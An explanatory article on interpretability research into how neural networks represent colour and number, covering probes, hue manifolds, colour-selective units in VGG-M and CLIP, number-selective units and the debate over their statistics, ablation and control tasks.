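# How neural networks represent colour and number: the evidence from interpretability

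## What it means for a network to represent a colour or a quantity

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes rules about colour or number into it, yet a trained network can often name the colour of a car in a photograph or pick the larger of two quantities, so something inside it must vary with colour and with quantity. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, record what a network computes between input and output and try to work out which parts of the computation stand for which properties of the input.

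To say that a network represents hue, or the number seven, can mean that its internal activity carries the information, that this activity has a particular shape (such as hues on a ring or numbers along a line), or that the network uses it to produce an answer. Testing these claims takes different experiments, and one can be true of a network without the others.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

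A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes on a new list. The list at a given point in the network, for a given input, is called an activation. An activation is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Each entry is called a unit, or artificial neuron.

Most language models that researchers now study are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Attention,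 one component of each layer, copies information from one token's vector into another's, so halfway through the model the vector at the word "banana" may also hold information about the words before it.

Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space and rotate the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. There is no particular reason for any one of its coordinates to represent red, or anything else, by itself. A "red neuron" is more likely to exist inside a layer, where many units pass through a nonlinear function one at a time and a rotation would change the result.

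A language model takes in a sequence of text tokens and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A vision network takes in pixels and outputs a label, or a vector that summarises the image for another program. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in text and an image and outputs text. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction, in which one module turns the words into vectors, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors of the same length, and a language model processes the mixed sequence. In the three VLMs they study, an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens, each a vector of between 3,584 and 4,096 numbers. Image generators take in text and output an image.

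### Colour and number as test cases

People worked out the structure of colour and number long before neural networks existed, so a researcher can predict how a network will represent them and then test that prediction. Most concepts have no known structure to compare with the network's. If a model's activations for "justice" turned out to lie on a sphere, nobody could say whether that was correct.

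The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines hue by how similar an area appears to red, yellow, green or blue, or to a combination of two neighbouring colours, when the four are "considered in a closed ring". A path from red through yellow, green and blue therefore returns to red. The CIE's definition of perceived colour also includes lightness (or brightness) and saturation (or chroma), roughly how far the colour is from grey. Pink and brick red have similar hues but differ in lightness and saturation.

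HSV (hue, saturation, value) is a simple recalculation of the red, green and blue intensities of a screen pixel. It gives hue as an angle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, which makes it convenient for generating test images. Equal steps in HSV do not look equally large, however, and a wide stretch of the wheel around 120 degrees simply looks green. CIELAB, which the CIE introduced in 1976, is an attempt at a space where distance matches what people see. Its coordinates are L* for lightness, a* for green to red and b* for blue to yellow. In the original version the difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance:

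ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

A colour difference of about 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions, according to Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*.

The choice of colour space changes which answer counts as right. The pure red, green and blue of a standard screen are equally far apart on the HSV wheel, but in CIELAB red and green are about 171 units apart and green and blue about 259. CIELAB is also imperfect. Its straight-line distance is only a rough guide beyond ten units or so, where most pairs of distinct colours lie, and the CIE has revised the distance formula more than once. CIELAB also describes human vision, whereas most of the models that Loyola and colleagues study have only processed text. Loyola and colleagues use CIELAB as a reference and do not expect such models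 to reproduce human perception, so a poor match is a finding about the model and not necessarily a fault in it.

Number has a simpler structure, an order plus a distance that anyone can compute by subtraction. But subtraction is a poor guide to how well people tell quantities apart. Weber's law, from 1834, holds that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the size of the thing:

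ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, takes 0.20 to lie in the human range. At that value, a person can just tell 24 dots from 20, or 120 from 100. If equal ratios are equally easy to notice, the natural scale is logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 1 and 2 is as wide as the gap between 500 and 1,000, and consecutive numbers get closer together as they increase.

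Cacioli draws on the efficient coding explanation. When small quantities are far more common than large ones, a system with limited capacity does best to represent the small ones more precisely. Numbers in text are skewed the same way, so it is reasonable to look for Weber-like spacing in a language model that has never received an image. Researchers disagree about whether it is there, and rival accounts describe number in language models as a line, a logarithmic line, a set of separate digits or a set of circles.

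### Pixels, words and the usual colour of things

A model can answer a colour question correctly for the wrong reason. If a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a ripe banana and asked what colour the banana is, it could get "yellow" from the pixels or from the word "banana", because bananas are associated with yellow in text. The colour in the pixels, the colour word and the object's usual colour coincide in most photographs, so an activation that tracks any of them will appear to track all of them. To separate them, a researcher needs images in which they differ, such as a banana painted blue or the word "red" printed in green ink.

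Text-only models receive no pixels, so their colour inputs are verbal descriptions, which need not contain a colour word. Loyola and colleagues use two datasets that pair descriptions with CIELAB coordinates. One contains plain phrases such as "dark green", and the other contains names that internet users made up, such as "garden's darkest night".

The string "12" is a numeral, twelve is its value or magnitude, and the number of eggs visible in a full carton is a count, technically called numerosity. The numerals 12 and 21 share both digits but differ in value by nine, while 199 and 200 share no digits and differ by one. If the test numbers are badly chosen, an activation that only reflects similar spelling could be mistaken for one that reflects value. Models also differ in how they split numerals into tokens. Of the 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 that Cacioli used, Llama-3 takes in 25 as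 single tokens, while Mistral splits every one into several. In images, an activation that reflects area could be mistaken for one that reflects count, since ten apples usually cover more of a picture than three.

### A hue circle with three colours

Suppose a network stored hue in two numbers and placed each hue on a circle of radius 1 at its HSV angle. Red would be at (1, 0), green at (-0.5, 0.87) and blue at (-0.5, -0.87).

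A probe is a small decoder that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The first coordinate is 1 for red and -0.5 for both green and blue, so a linear probe can identify red among these three colours by checking whether that coordinate is above 0.25. The probe measures how far an activation reaches along one straight line through the space, which is called a direction.

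Reading out the hue angle is harder, because a linear formula can be right for three colours and wrong for others. Write x and y for the two coordinates. The formula 120 - 120x - 69.3y correctly returns 0 for red, 120 for green and 240 for blue. But it also returns 0 for yellow, which is at 60 degrees, at the point (0.5, 0.87). It returns 240 for cyan, which is at 180 degrees, and 120 for magenta, which is at 300. Along the circle, every linear readout has the form A cos(θ - φ) + c, where θ is the hue angle and the other letters are constants. This function rises once and falls once per turn, so it takes nearly all of its values twice, giving two different hues the same reading. The angle therefore does not lie along any single direction, but it can be calculated from the two coordinates together by trigonometry.

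A curve or surface like this, along which a continuous property varies, is called a manifold. In the toy network, redness is a direction and hue is a manifold. The distinction matters when someone edits an activation. The midpoint of the straight line from red to cyan is (0, 0), which has no hue, while the point halfway between them along the circle is a yellowish green.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as a function from inputs to a vector of one or more numbers. Their one-dimensional example is the value of an integer token. A feature with several dimensions is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split, but a full hue circle cannot, because its two coordinates constrain each other,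 so when x is 1, y must be 0. Using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year on circles inside two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. These circles lie in flat, low-dimensional subspaces, so researchers can still call them linear in one sense, though no single direction captures them.

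### Presence, shape and use

To find out whether information is present, researchers record single units while varying the input, or train a probe and test it on inputs it did not see in training. Success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network itself extracts it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) states that probes measure information content and are fundamentally unable to measure causal properties. One reason can be seen in the toy circle, where any direction within 60 degrees of red's own separates red perfectly from green and blue. A working probe therefore does not show which of these directions, if any, the later layers read.

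Finding the shape of a representation requires comparing the distances between items. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, define each candidate shape by a rule for how far apart two items should be. For a line, the distance is the difference between the labels; for a logarithmic line, the difference between their logarithms; for a circle, the length of the chord; and for a set of clusters, 0 for identical items and 1 for all others. For hue, with a full turn counted as 1 on the line, three of these rules give the following distances from red:

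| Distance from red to | Line | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (60°) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Green (120°) | 0.33 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Cyan (180°) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Blue (240°) | 0.67 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Magenta (300°) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |

Researchers can't distinguish a circle from separate clusters using only red, green and blue, because all three pairs of colours are the same distance apart on the circle (1.73 for a radius of 1). A study of hue needs many more colours. Savietto and colleagues used 100 and found a closed but uneven loop in their vision-language models.

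Tiblias and colleagues find the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces each set of ideal distances, then measure the remaining mismatch on held-out items. Rival shapes often score similarly, so they also run statistical tests before choosing one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances inside the network directly with the predicted ones, without a projection. The 325 pairs it compares for 26 numbers are not independent, so Cacioli checks each correlation against 10,000 random reshufflings.

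To show that a network uses a representation, researchers must intervene by changing its activations while it runs. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In steering, they move the activations along a chosen direction or manifold. Savietto and colleagues steer by measuring how far an activation extends along the direction for colour A, subtracting that component, and adding one of the same size along the direction for colour B. On the toy circle, this moves red, (1, 0), to blue, (-0.5, -0.87). If a vision-language model then calls a red flower blue, these directions affect its answer.

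The direction a probe uses to detect a colour often affects the network's output less than the probe would suggest. When Savietto and colleagues steered with directions from probes trained to detect each colour, two of their three vision-language models, Qwen and Gemma, reported the new colour in only 3.7% of attempts. Directions computed by averaging the activations for each colour succeeded in 84.7% and 95.7% of attempts.

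Philosophers of the field have a stricter standard for the word "representation". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) both apply three criteria. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The third criterion is reasonable because only something that stands for a colour can be wrong about it. If a green patch produces the activation that normally goes with red, and the model answers "red", it makes sense to say that the network got the colour wrong. Researchers can cause such errors deliberately by changing the activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read the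 state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers changed one tile in the activations from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions of the next move changed accordingly.

These criteria do not include shape, and a network does not necessarily use a representation that has a tidy shape. Tiblias and colleagues did find evidence of use for dates and times. Adding noise to the subspace that held the manifold harmed the models' reasoning, while the same noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. But Cacioli found that two language models spaced durations and physical distances logarithmically, yet performed at chance when asked which of two was larger. For numbers, pushing activations along a magnitude direction had about 4.1 times the effect of random pushes in early layers, where the logarithmic spacing was weakest, and only 1.2 times in later layers, where it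 was strongest. The result for later layers is less secure, since a straight push can miss a representation that the network uses in some other way.

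## Single units that respond to colour or to number

Neuroscientists have long studied animal vision by recording one cell at a time while they change what the animal sees. Interpretability researchers do the same with artificial units, but they can record every unit in a layer at once and use as many images as they like. They run images that differ in the property of interest, such as hue or the number of dots, through the network, and call a unit selective if its activation depends on that property. To decide whether the dependence is strong enough, they use either a selectivity index, which is a score that usually runs from 0 to 1, or a statistical test.

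A tuning curve plots a unit's average activation against a property such as colour or number. If a unit averages 0.2 for one dot, 0.9 for four dots and 0.3 for sixteen, its curve peaks at four, which is called its preferred number. But the unit may be responding to some other property that was greatest in the four-dot images, and most disputes about selective units are about how well the images rule this out.

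### Colour-selective units in an object-recognition network

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017), Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues looked for colour-selective units in VGG-M, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to a particular local pattern wherever it occurs. VGG-M has 96 filters in its first convolutional layer, 256 in the second and 512 in each of the other three. Rafegas and colleagues treated each filter as one unit.

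The researchers took their images from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train VGG-M, rather than designing test images. For each unit, they found the patches that activated it most strongly, up to 100 in total. They then averaged these patches, giving more weight to those with stronger activations, to produce a blurred picture of what the unit responds to.

To score the picture for colour, they plotted its pixels in a colour space with one axis for intensity, from dark to light, and two for colour. They found the direction v along which the pixels spread out most and measured its angle to the intensity axis b:

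α = (1/90) × arccos( b·v / (|b| |v|) )

The index is 0 if the pixels range from black through grey to white, because they spread along the intensity axis. It is 1 if they range from red to green at constant intensity, because they spread at 90 degrees to that axis.

By this measure, about 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. Because the layers also get larger, the number of colour-selective units rises, from roughly 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and 100 in each deeper one. Some units therefore still respond to colour as the network moves from edges and textures to whole objects.

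There is another way to define the index. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), a study of how random recolouring of training images affects a network, compares a unit's response to colour patches with its response to greyscale copies of them:

α = 1 − (total activation for the greyscale copies) / (total activation for the colour patches)

If removing the colour reduces the total from 80 to 56, the index is 0.3. The study treats units above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and units below 0.1 as practically colour-blind.

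These definitions can classify the same unit differently. If a unit responds to any vivid colour, the patches that activate it most would be red, green, blue and purple. These average to something greyish, so the index of Rafegas and colleagues would be low even though greyscale patches hardly activate the unit. A unit that responds to the outline of a ladybird would have a high index, because nearly all its top patches would contain red, even if a grey ladybird activated it just as strongly. The greyscale comparison is better evidence that the colour itself drives the unit, because it is a small controlled experiment.

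Rafegas and colleagues also tested the whole VGG-M network on photographs in colour and in greyscale. Its top prediction was wrong for 27.5% of the colour images and 51.1% of the greyscale versions. They take this as evidence against a common belief in computer vision that colour is dispensable. The drop in accuracy is large, but some of it may come from giving greyscale images to a network trained mostly on colour ones. Because the experiment removes colour from the input and leaves every unit in place, it cannot show which units the network relied on.

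### Colour words and shown colours in CLIP

Unlike VGG-M, which takes only images as input, CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector, and training made the vectors for each image and its caption similar. A researcher can get a colour name from CLIP by supplying an image and a list of sentences such as "The color of the object is red", one for each colour, and picking the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's.

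Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, did this with 440,000 synthetic images. Each showed one shape on a plain background of a different colour, drawn from eleven basic colours. White, grey and black are achromatic, meaning that they have no hue, and the other eight are chromatic. CLIP's accuracy depended heavily on which kind of colour was where:

| Object | Background | Correct when the sentence is about the object | Correct when the sentence is about the background |
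|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic | Chromatic | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Achromatic | Achromatic | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Chromatic | Achromatic | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Achromatic | Chromatic | 0.2% | 99.95% |

In the first two rows, CLIP's choice of colour depends on which part of the image the sentence mentions. In the last two, it almost always picks the chromatic colour regardless, so the 99.95% is not evidence of skill at the task. For example, given a grey square on a pink background, CLIP matches the image to "pink", which is right only if the sentence is about the background.

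Arias and colleagues then tested CLIP on a version of the Stroop test, in which people see a colour word printed in another colour and have to name the colour of the ink. On a white background, CLIP chose the written word for 81.1% of images and the letter colour for 16.7%. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the word for 59.5%, the background colour for 38.0% and the letter colour for 2.4%. The wording "The text says" followed by a colour raised the share of written words to 85.2%, but none of the five wordings they tried raised the share for the letter colour above 2.4%.

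To look for a cause, Arias and colleagues examined the units of the image encoder. Using greyscale comparisons, they found a slightly lower share of colour-selective units than is usual in object-recognition networks. The distribution of hues these units preferred closely matched that of ImageNet (correlation 0.965). Some of that match comes from the method, since the patches used to find each unit's preferred hue were also from ImageNet.

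They also sorted the units by their responses to the Stroop images. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and scored it for each label by the share of their total activation that came from images with that label. Colour units score highly for one colour, whether it appears in the letters or the background. Colour-word units score highly for one colour name, whatever the colour of the letters. Multimodal colour units score highly for one colour whether it appears as a word, in the letters or in the background. Other units respond to any written word, and some never reach half of their maximum ImageNet activation on any Stroop image.

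Colour units, many of them achromatic, were common in the early layers, and colour-word units became more frequent with depth. Multimodal colour units were fewer and appeared in the shallower layers. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found multimodal units in deep layers, where they represented complex concepts. One possible explanation is that an early unit that seems to respond to the word "red" may be responding to part of a letter. Units in early layers cover only a small area of the image (7 by 7 pixels in the first layer of VGG-M, for instance), which is too small for most printed words.

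Arias and colleagues suggest that CLIP's difficulties could arise because it has many text units and few multimodal colour units. This is plausible, but they did not change any of these units' activations to see whether CLIP's answers changed.

### Units tuned to the number of dots

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) made the best-known claim about number in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*. They trained a convolutional network to classify ImageNet photographs, which it did with 49.9% accuracy, but never trained it to count. They then removed the part that outputs categories, showed the rest of the network images of dots, and recorded the responses of the last remaining layer.

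The images contained 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots, in three sets. In the standard set, all dots had a radius of about 7 pixels, so more dots covered more area. The first control set kept the total area at 1,200 pixels and the average spacing roughly constant. In the second control set, the items had various shapes and, when there were more than four, fitted the same pentagonal outline. Each combination of number and set had seven images, for a total of 336 (7 × 3 × 16).

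No single set isolates number. In the constant-area set, for example, a lone dot has a radius of about 20 pixels, while thirty dots each have a radius of under 4, so a unit that responds to small dots would appear to respond to large numbers. Testing whether a unit responds to number therefore requires comparing its responses across all three sets. A unit that responds to total area will respond more to thirty dots than to one in the standard set but equally to both in the constant-area set, and that inconsistency should show that it isn't responding to number.

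Nasr and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) to detect such inconsistencies. This test splits the variation in a unit's activation into parts associated with number, with the image set, and with an interaction between the two, which is present when the effect of number differs between sets. They called a unit number-selective if number had a statistically significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the image set nor the interaction did.

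Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Here a unit is one filter at one position. The layer has 768 filters on a 7 by 7 grid, and all 49 copies of a filter share the same weights, so the 3,601 units are not independent findings. The 9.6% is also not directly comparable with the colour percentages for VGG-M, which count each filter once.

The tuning curves resembled those of neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex. Each unit's activation was greatest at its preferred number and declined on either side. Just over half of the selective units preferred one or two dots. On a linear scale, the curves became wider as the preferred number increased, while on a logarithmic scale their width was nearly constant, as Weber's law predicts. However, square-root and cube-root scales fitted the data about as well as the logarithmic scale.

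Part of this resemblance comes from the method. Nasr and colleagues defined a unit's preferred number as the one with the highest average response, then averaged the curves of all units with the same preference. The averaged curve must peak at the preferred number, even if the individual curves are noise. The gradual decline on both sides and the regular widening are more informative, because grouping units by preference does not guarantee them.

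Nasr and colleagues trained a separate small network to judge from the selective units whether two images had the same number of dots. It was correct for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It made more mistakes when the numbers were close together and, for the same difference, when they were large. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials. These results show that the units carry information that helps with matching numbers. But the small network was trained to use these units and had no other input, so its errors were bound to depend on them. The test doesn't show whether the original network used the units to recognise objects.

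### Number-selective units in untrained networks

Units tuned to number also appear in a network that has learned nothing, which suggests that they do not depend on learning to recognise objects. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used AlexNet, another convolutional network for object recognition. They shuffled the weights of the filters in each layer, which destroys whatever the network had learned but keeps the same collection of weights. They then showed it images of 1 to 30 dots, again in three sets, and still found units tuned to number.

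In the group's full study, published in 2021, Kim and colleagues propose a mechanism. According to KAIST, the Korean university where they work, the tuning comes from combining units whose activation rises with number and units whose activation falls. For example, suppose one unit outputs log₂(n) for n dots and another outputs 5 − n/6. Their sum is 4.8 for one dot, 6.7 for eight and 4.9 for thirty, so a unit that adds them responds most strongly to about eight dots. This requires no training, as long as the rising curve flattens out while the other keeps falling.

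Nasr and colleagues had considered units whose responses rise or fall with number and thought them unimportant. These made up only 0.5% of the units in their network's last layer, and 0.9% and 2.3% in the two layers before it. Setting the responses of all these units to zero barely changed the share of tuned units or their average tuning curves. This is evidence against Kim's mechanism in their network, but it is weaker than it may seem, because they counted a unit as rising or falling only if it passed the test for number selectivity, preferred 1 or 30, and had a tuning curve that a straight line fitted moderately well. A unit that rises steadily with number but also responds to dot size could fail the selectivity test, and they would then have neither counted nor silenced it.

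*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* studied an earlier type of model, which learned to reproduce images without labels. Its main finding was also of units whose responses rose or fell steadily with number. The network had 23 number-sensitive units before learning and 62 afterwards. Training also seems to matter in the kind of network that Nasr and colleagues studied. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* found that about 10% of units in a trained object-recognition network were number-selective, including some that responded most strongly to an empty display. The untrained version had such units too, but their preferences clustered at the smallest and largest numbers and their responses were more variable.

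### How the count depends on the number of test images

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) gave the architecture used by Nasr and colleagues random weights and repeated the test with 336 images. The test classified 12.8% of the units as number-selective, more than in the trained network. Kim and colleagues treat tuned units in an untrained network as a discovery about where number sense could come from, whereas Zhang and Wu consider them absurd and a sign that something is wrong with the test.

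Zhang and Wu's main evidence comes from adding more images. In the network trained on objects, the share of selective units fell from 9.6% with seven images per combination of number and set to about 2% with twenty, and to zero with eighty. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network. They attribute the higher shares to testing tens of thousands of units with only a few hundred images.

The design of the test suggests a more specific explanation, which is that small sensitivities to size, area or density can go unnoticed when there are few images. To qualify, a unit must show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of anything else. But a nonsignificant effect can be a real one that the experiment was too small to detect. Suppose a unit responds more to one image set than to another, by 0.2 standard deviations of its ordinary variation. With seven images per combination,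 there are 112 images in each set, and the standard error of the difference between two sets is about 0.13. The effect is 1.5 times its standard error, well below the 2.6 or so needed for p < 0.01, so the unit passes. With eighty images per combination, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the effect is five times its standard error, so the unit fails.

If every unit ignored both number and image set, about 1% of the 37,632 units, or some 370, would still pass by chance at any sample size. The count instead falls to zero, which means that practically every unit had some sensitivity to the image set or to its interaction with number that enough images exposed. So Zhang and Wu are right that 9.6% is not the share of units that respond to number alone.

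The study's own control experiment counts against the stronger claim that the network lacks information about number. The same architecture, trained on 9,600 images to name the number of dots directly, reached 95.6% accuracy on similar images, and 68.4% of its units were number-selective. About 60% were still selective when tested with a hundred images per combination, so units can pass the test with plenty of data. When dot sizes varied by 50% more than in training, no units were selective at a hundred images per combination, but the network still named the number correctly 64.2% of the time.

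A network with no number-selective units, by this definition, was right about ten times as often as random guessing among sixteen answers, which would give 6.25%. It was especially reliable for one, two and four dots. The ANOVA rejects any unit that mixes number with something else, however much information about number it carries. Zhang and Wu's broader conclusion, that a network trained on objects has no number sense at all, does not follow from the disappearance of number-selective units.

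More images also don't help if the image sets share a confounding feature, and the dots' total perimeter is a good candidate. In the standard set of Nasr and colleagues, it grows in proportion to the number of dots. In the constant-area set, it grows with the square root of their number, so thirty dots still have about 5.5 times the perimeter of one. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, used a more systematic design, varying number, size and spacing independently to estimate the influence of each. They trained 144 networks on unlabelled dot images and added a simple classifier to choose which of two images had more dots.

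The classifier's choices define a direction in this space of images along which an image became more likely to be chosen as the larger one. After one pass through the training images, that direction was 11.7 degrees from total perimeter and 15.6 degrees from number, so the choices followed perimeter more closely. After 200 passes, it was 16.0 degrees from perimeter and 4.5 degrees from number. Human adults in the same task also relied mainly on number, but size or spacing also influenced 35 of the 40. Perhaps we should not expect a single unit to respond to number alone.

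Later studies have taken the objection into account to varying degrees. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, cite it as a possible methodological problem and count units in two ways. One count includes only units that respond to number and not to the type of image, while the other includes every unit that responds to number, whatever else affects it. The two counts give very different results in different layers, so any count of number units needs to specify the definition used.

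### Removing units

A unit can be selective without contributing to the output. Later layers may not use its activation, or many other units may carry the same information. To check whether a unit contributes, researchers can ablate (delete) it by setting its activation to zero, then measure how much worse the network performs.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review experiments that removed units from image classifiers. The experiments measured selectivity for object categories, such as a strong response to one class of image. A unit's selectivity had little relationship to how much overall accuracy fell when it was removed. Selectivity was weakly related to the largest drop in accuracy for any single category, with a correlation of about −0.22. If that relationship is linear, selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation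 in this drop between units. Some highly selective units were critical for a category, but many were not.

These results concern categories, and colour or number could be different, but they make it risky to infer that a unit is important because it has a clean tuning curve. Neither Rafegas and colleagues nor Arias and colleagues deleted the colour units they identified. Nasr and colleagues deleted only the rising and falling units, which lowered the accuracy of their number-matching network from 81% to 77%. Some loss was inevitable, because the deleted units included some of that network's inputs.

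Mistry and colleagues took a network trained on object recognition and trained it to name the number of dots, from one to nine, in images where size, area and density were balanced. Accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to chance, to 99.6%. Of the units in the last layer that were selective for number alone before this training, 2.9% kept the same preferred number, 17% switched to another number and 80% stopped being selective.

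Deleting the units that had kept their preference left accuracy at 99.7%. Keeping only those units in the layer reduced it to 25%, which is above the 11% expected by chance but of little practical use. Mistry and colleagues conclude that the original number units were not critical to the representations that formed with training. The deletions support only the narrower claim that the trained network can do without the few units that kept their preference. Units that switched preference might have given training a useful starting point, and deleting the unchanged units after training cannot test that.

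If deleting a unit does no harm, this may only mean that other units can take over. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers can remove more than 85% of the parameters of some networks with minimal loss. A harmful deletion is more informative, but it shows only that the network needed the unit's activation for something, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

After number training, 86% of the units in the last layer of Mistry and colleagues' network responded both to number and to the type of image. Almost none of these would count as pure number detectors, yet the network was nearly perfect. A layer can evidently represent number accurately even when each unit mixes number with other properties. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports something similar for pictures of ordinary scenes: groups of AlexNet units jointly represent number, more strongly in the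 trained network than in an untrained one. Testing units one by one and discarding the mixed ones would miss most of such a code, so finding it requires a decoder that combines many units.

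## Decoding colour and number from activations

Probes read many units at once. To find out whether a language model represents the size of numbers, for example, a researcher runs the model on thousands of texts that contain numerals, saves the activation at each numeral, and looks for a formula that estimates the numbers' values from the activations. The basic idea is simple (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*), but it is much harder to say what a successful probe shows about the network.

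### Training and testing a probe

If h is the activation at a numeral with value x, a linear probe for magnitude predicts w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (log₂ x − w·h − b)² + λ|w|²

The first term is the squared error, summed over the training examples. The second penalises large probe weights, which makes the probe less sensitive to chance patterns in those examples. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the first of two numbers is larger, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights.

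Researchers have to test a probe on examples that were not used to train it, because it has so many weights. In a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, an activation often has 4,096 coordinates. A linear formula with 4,096 weights and a constant can usually fit 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if the values it has to predict are random. Researchers often set aside a third set of examples for choosing which layer to report, because if they picked the layer with the best test score out of 32, that score would partly reflect luck.

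The choice of test data also matters. If photographs of bananas appear in both the training and test data, a colour probe can do well on the test by learning that whatever looks like a banana is yellow. Researchers can prevent this by keeping every photograph of a banana out of the training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to detect this kind of memorisation. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by memorising each word's usual label. In the control task, each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only do well by identifying each word and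 memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

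*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, so the task may be trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the network's activations may make the random labels easier to learn.

A control is also only useful if it matches the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut is an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, so one set of control labels is random but fixed for each position. For numbers, a researcher could give each numeral a random value, and for the usual colours of objects, give each kind of object a random colour. If the test contains only kinds of object absent from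 training, memorising these random colours doesn't help, and any probe scores at chance. Testing on new kinds of object therefore serves much of the same purpose as a control task.

### Comparing numbers in different notations

Some language models struggle to answer "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used probes to test whether such models represent the size of each number. All seven models they studied, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation.

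The researchers generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation at its last token. They therefore assumed that log-magnitude lies along a line, whereas other researchers have trained probes for separate digits or for positions on circles.

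In Mistral 7B, the best probe had a median error of about 2.3%, or about 13 for the number 580. Its R², the share of the variation in log-magnitude that it accounted for, was above 0.998. Even a formula that used only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99 if the numbers are spread evenly over the eight lengths and within each length. But that formula's median error would be more than 50%, so the probe's 2.3% is good evidence that the activations also reflect the leading digits.

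The probes were less precise on real text, with a median error of 19.06% and an R² of 0.51 on numerals from arXiv papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. They also say the probes reached 2.3% only by overfitting to very specific prompts.

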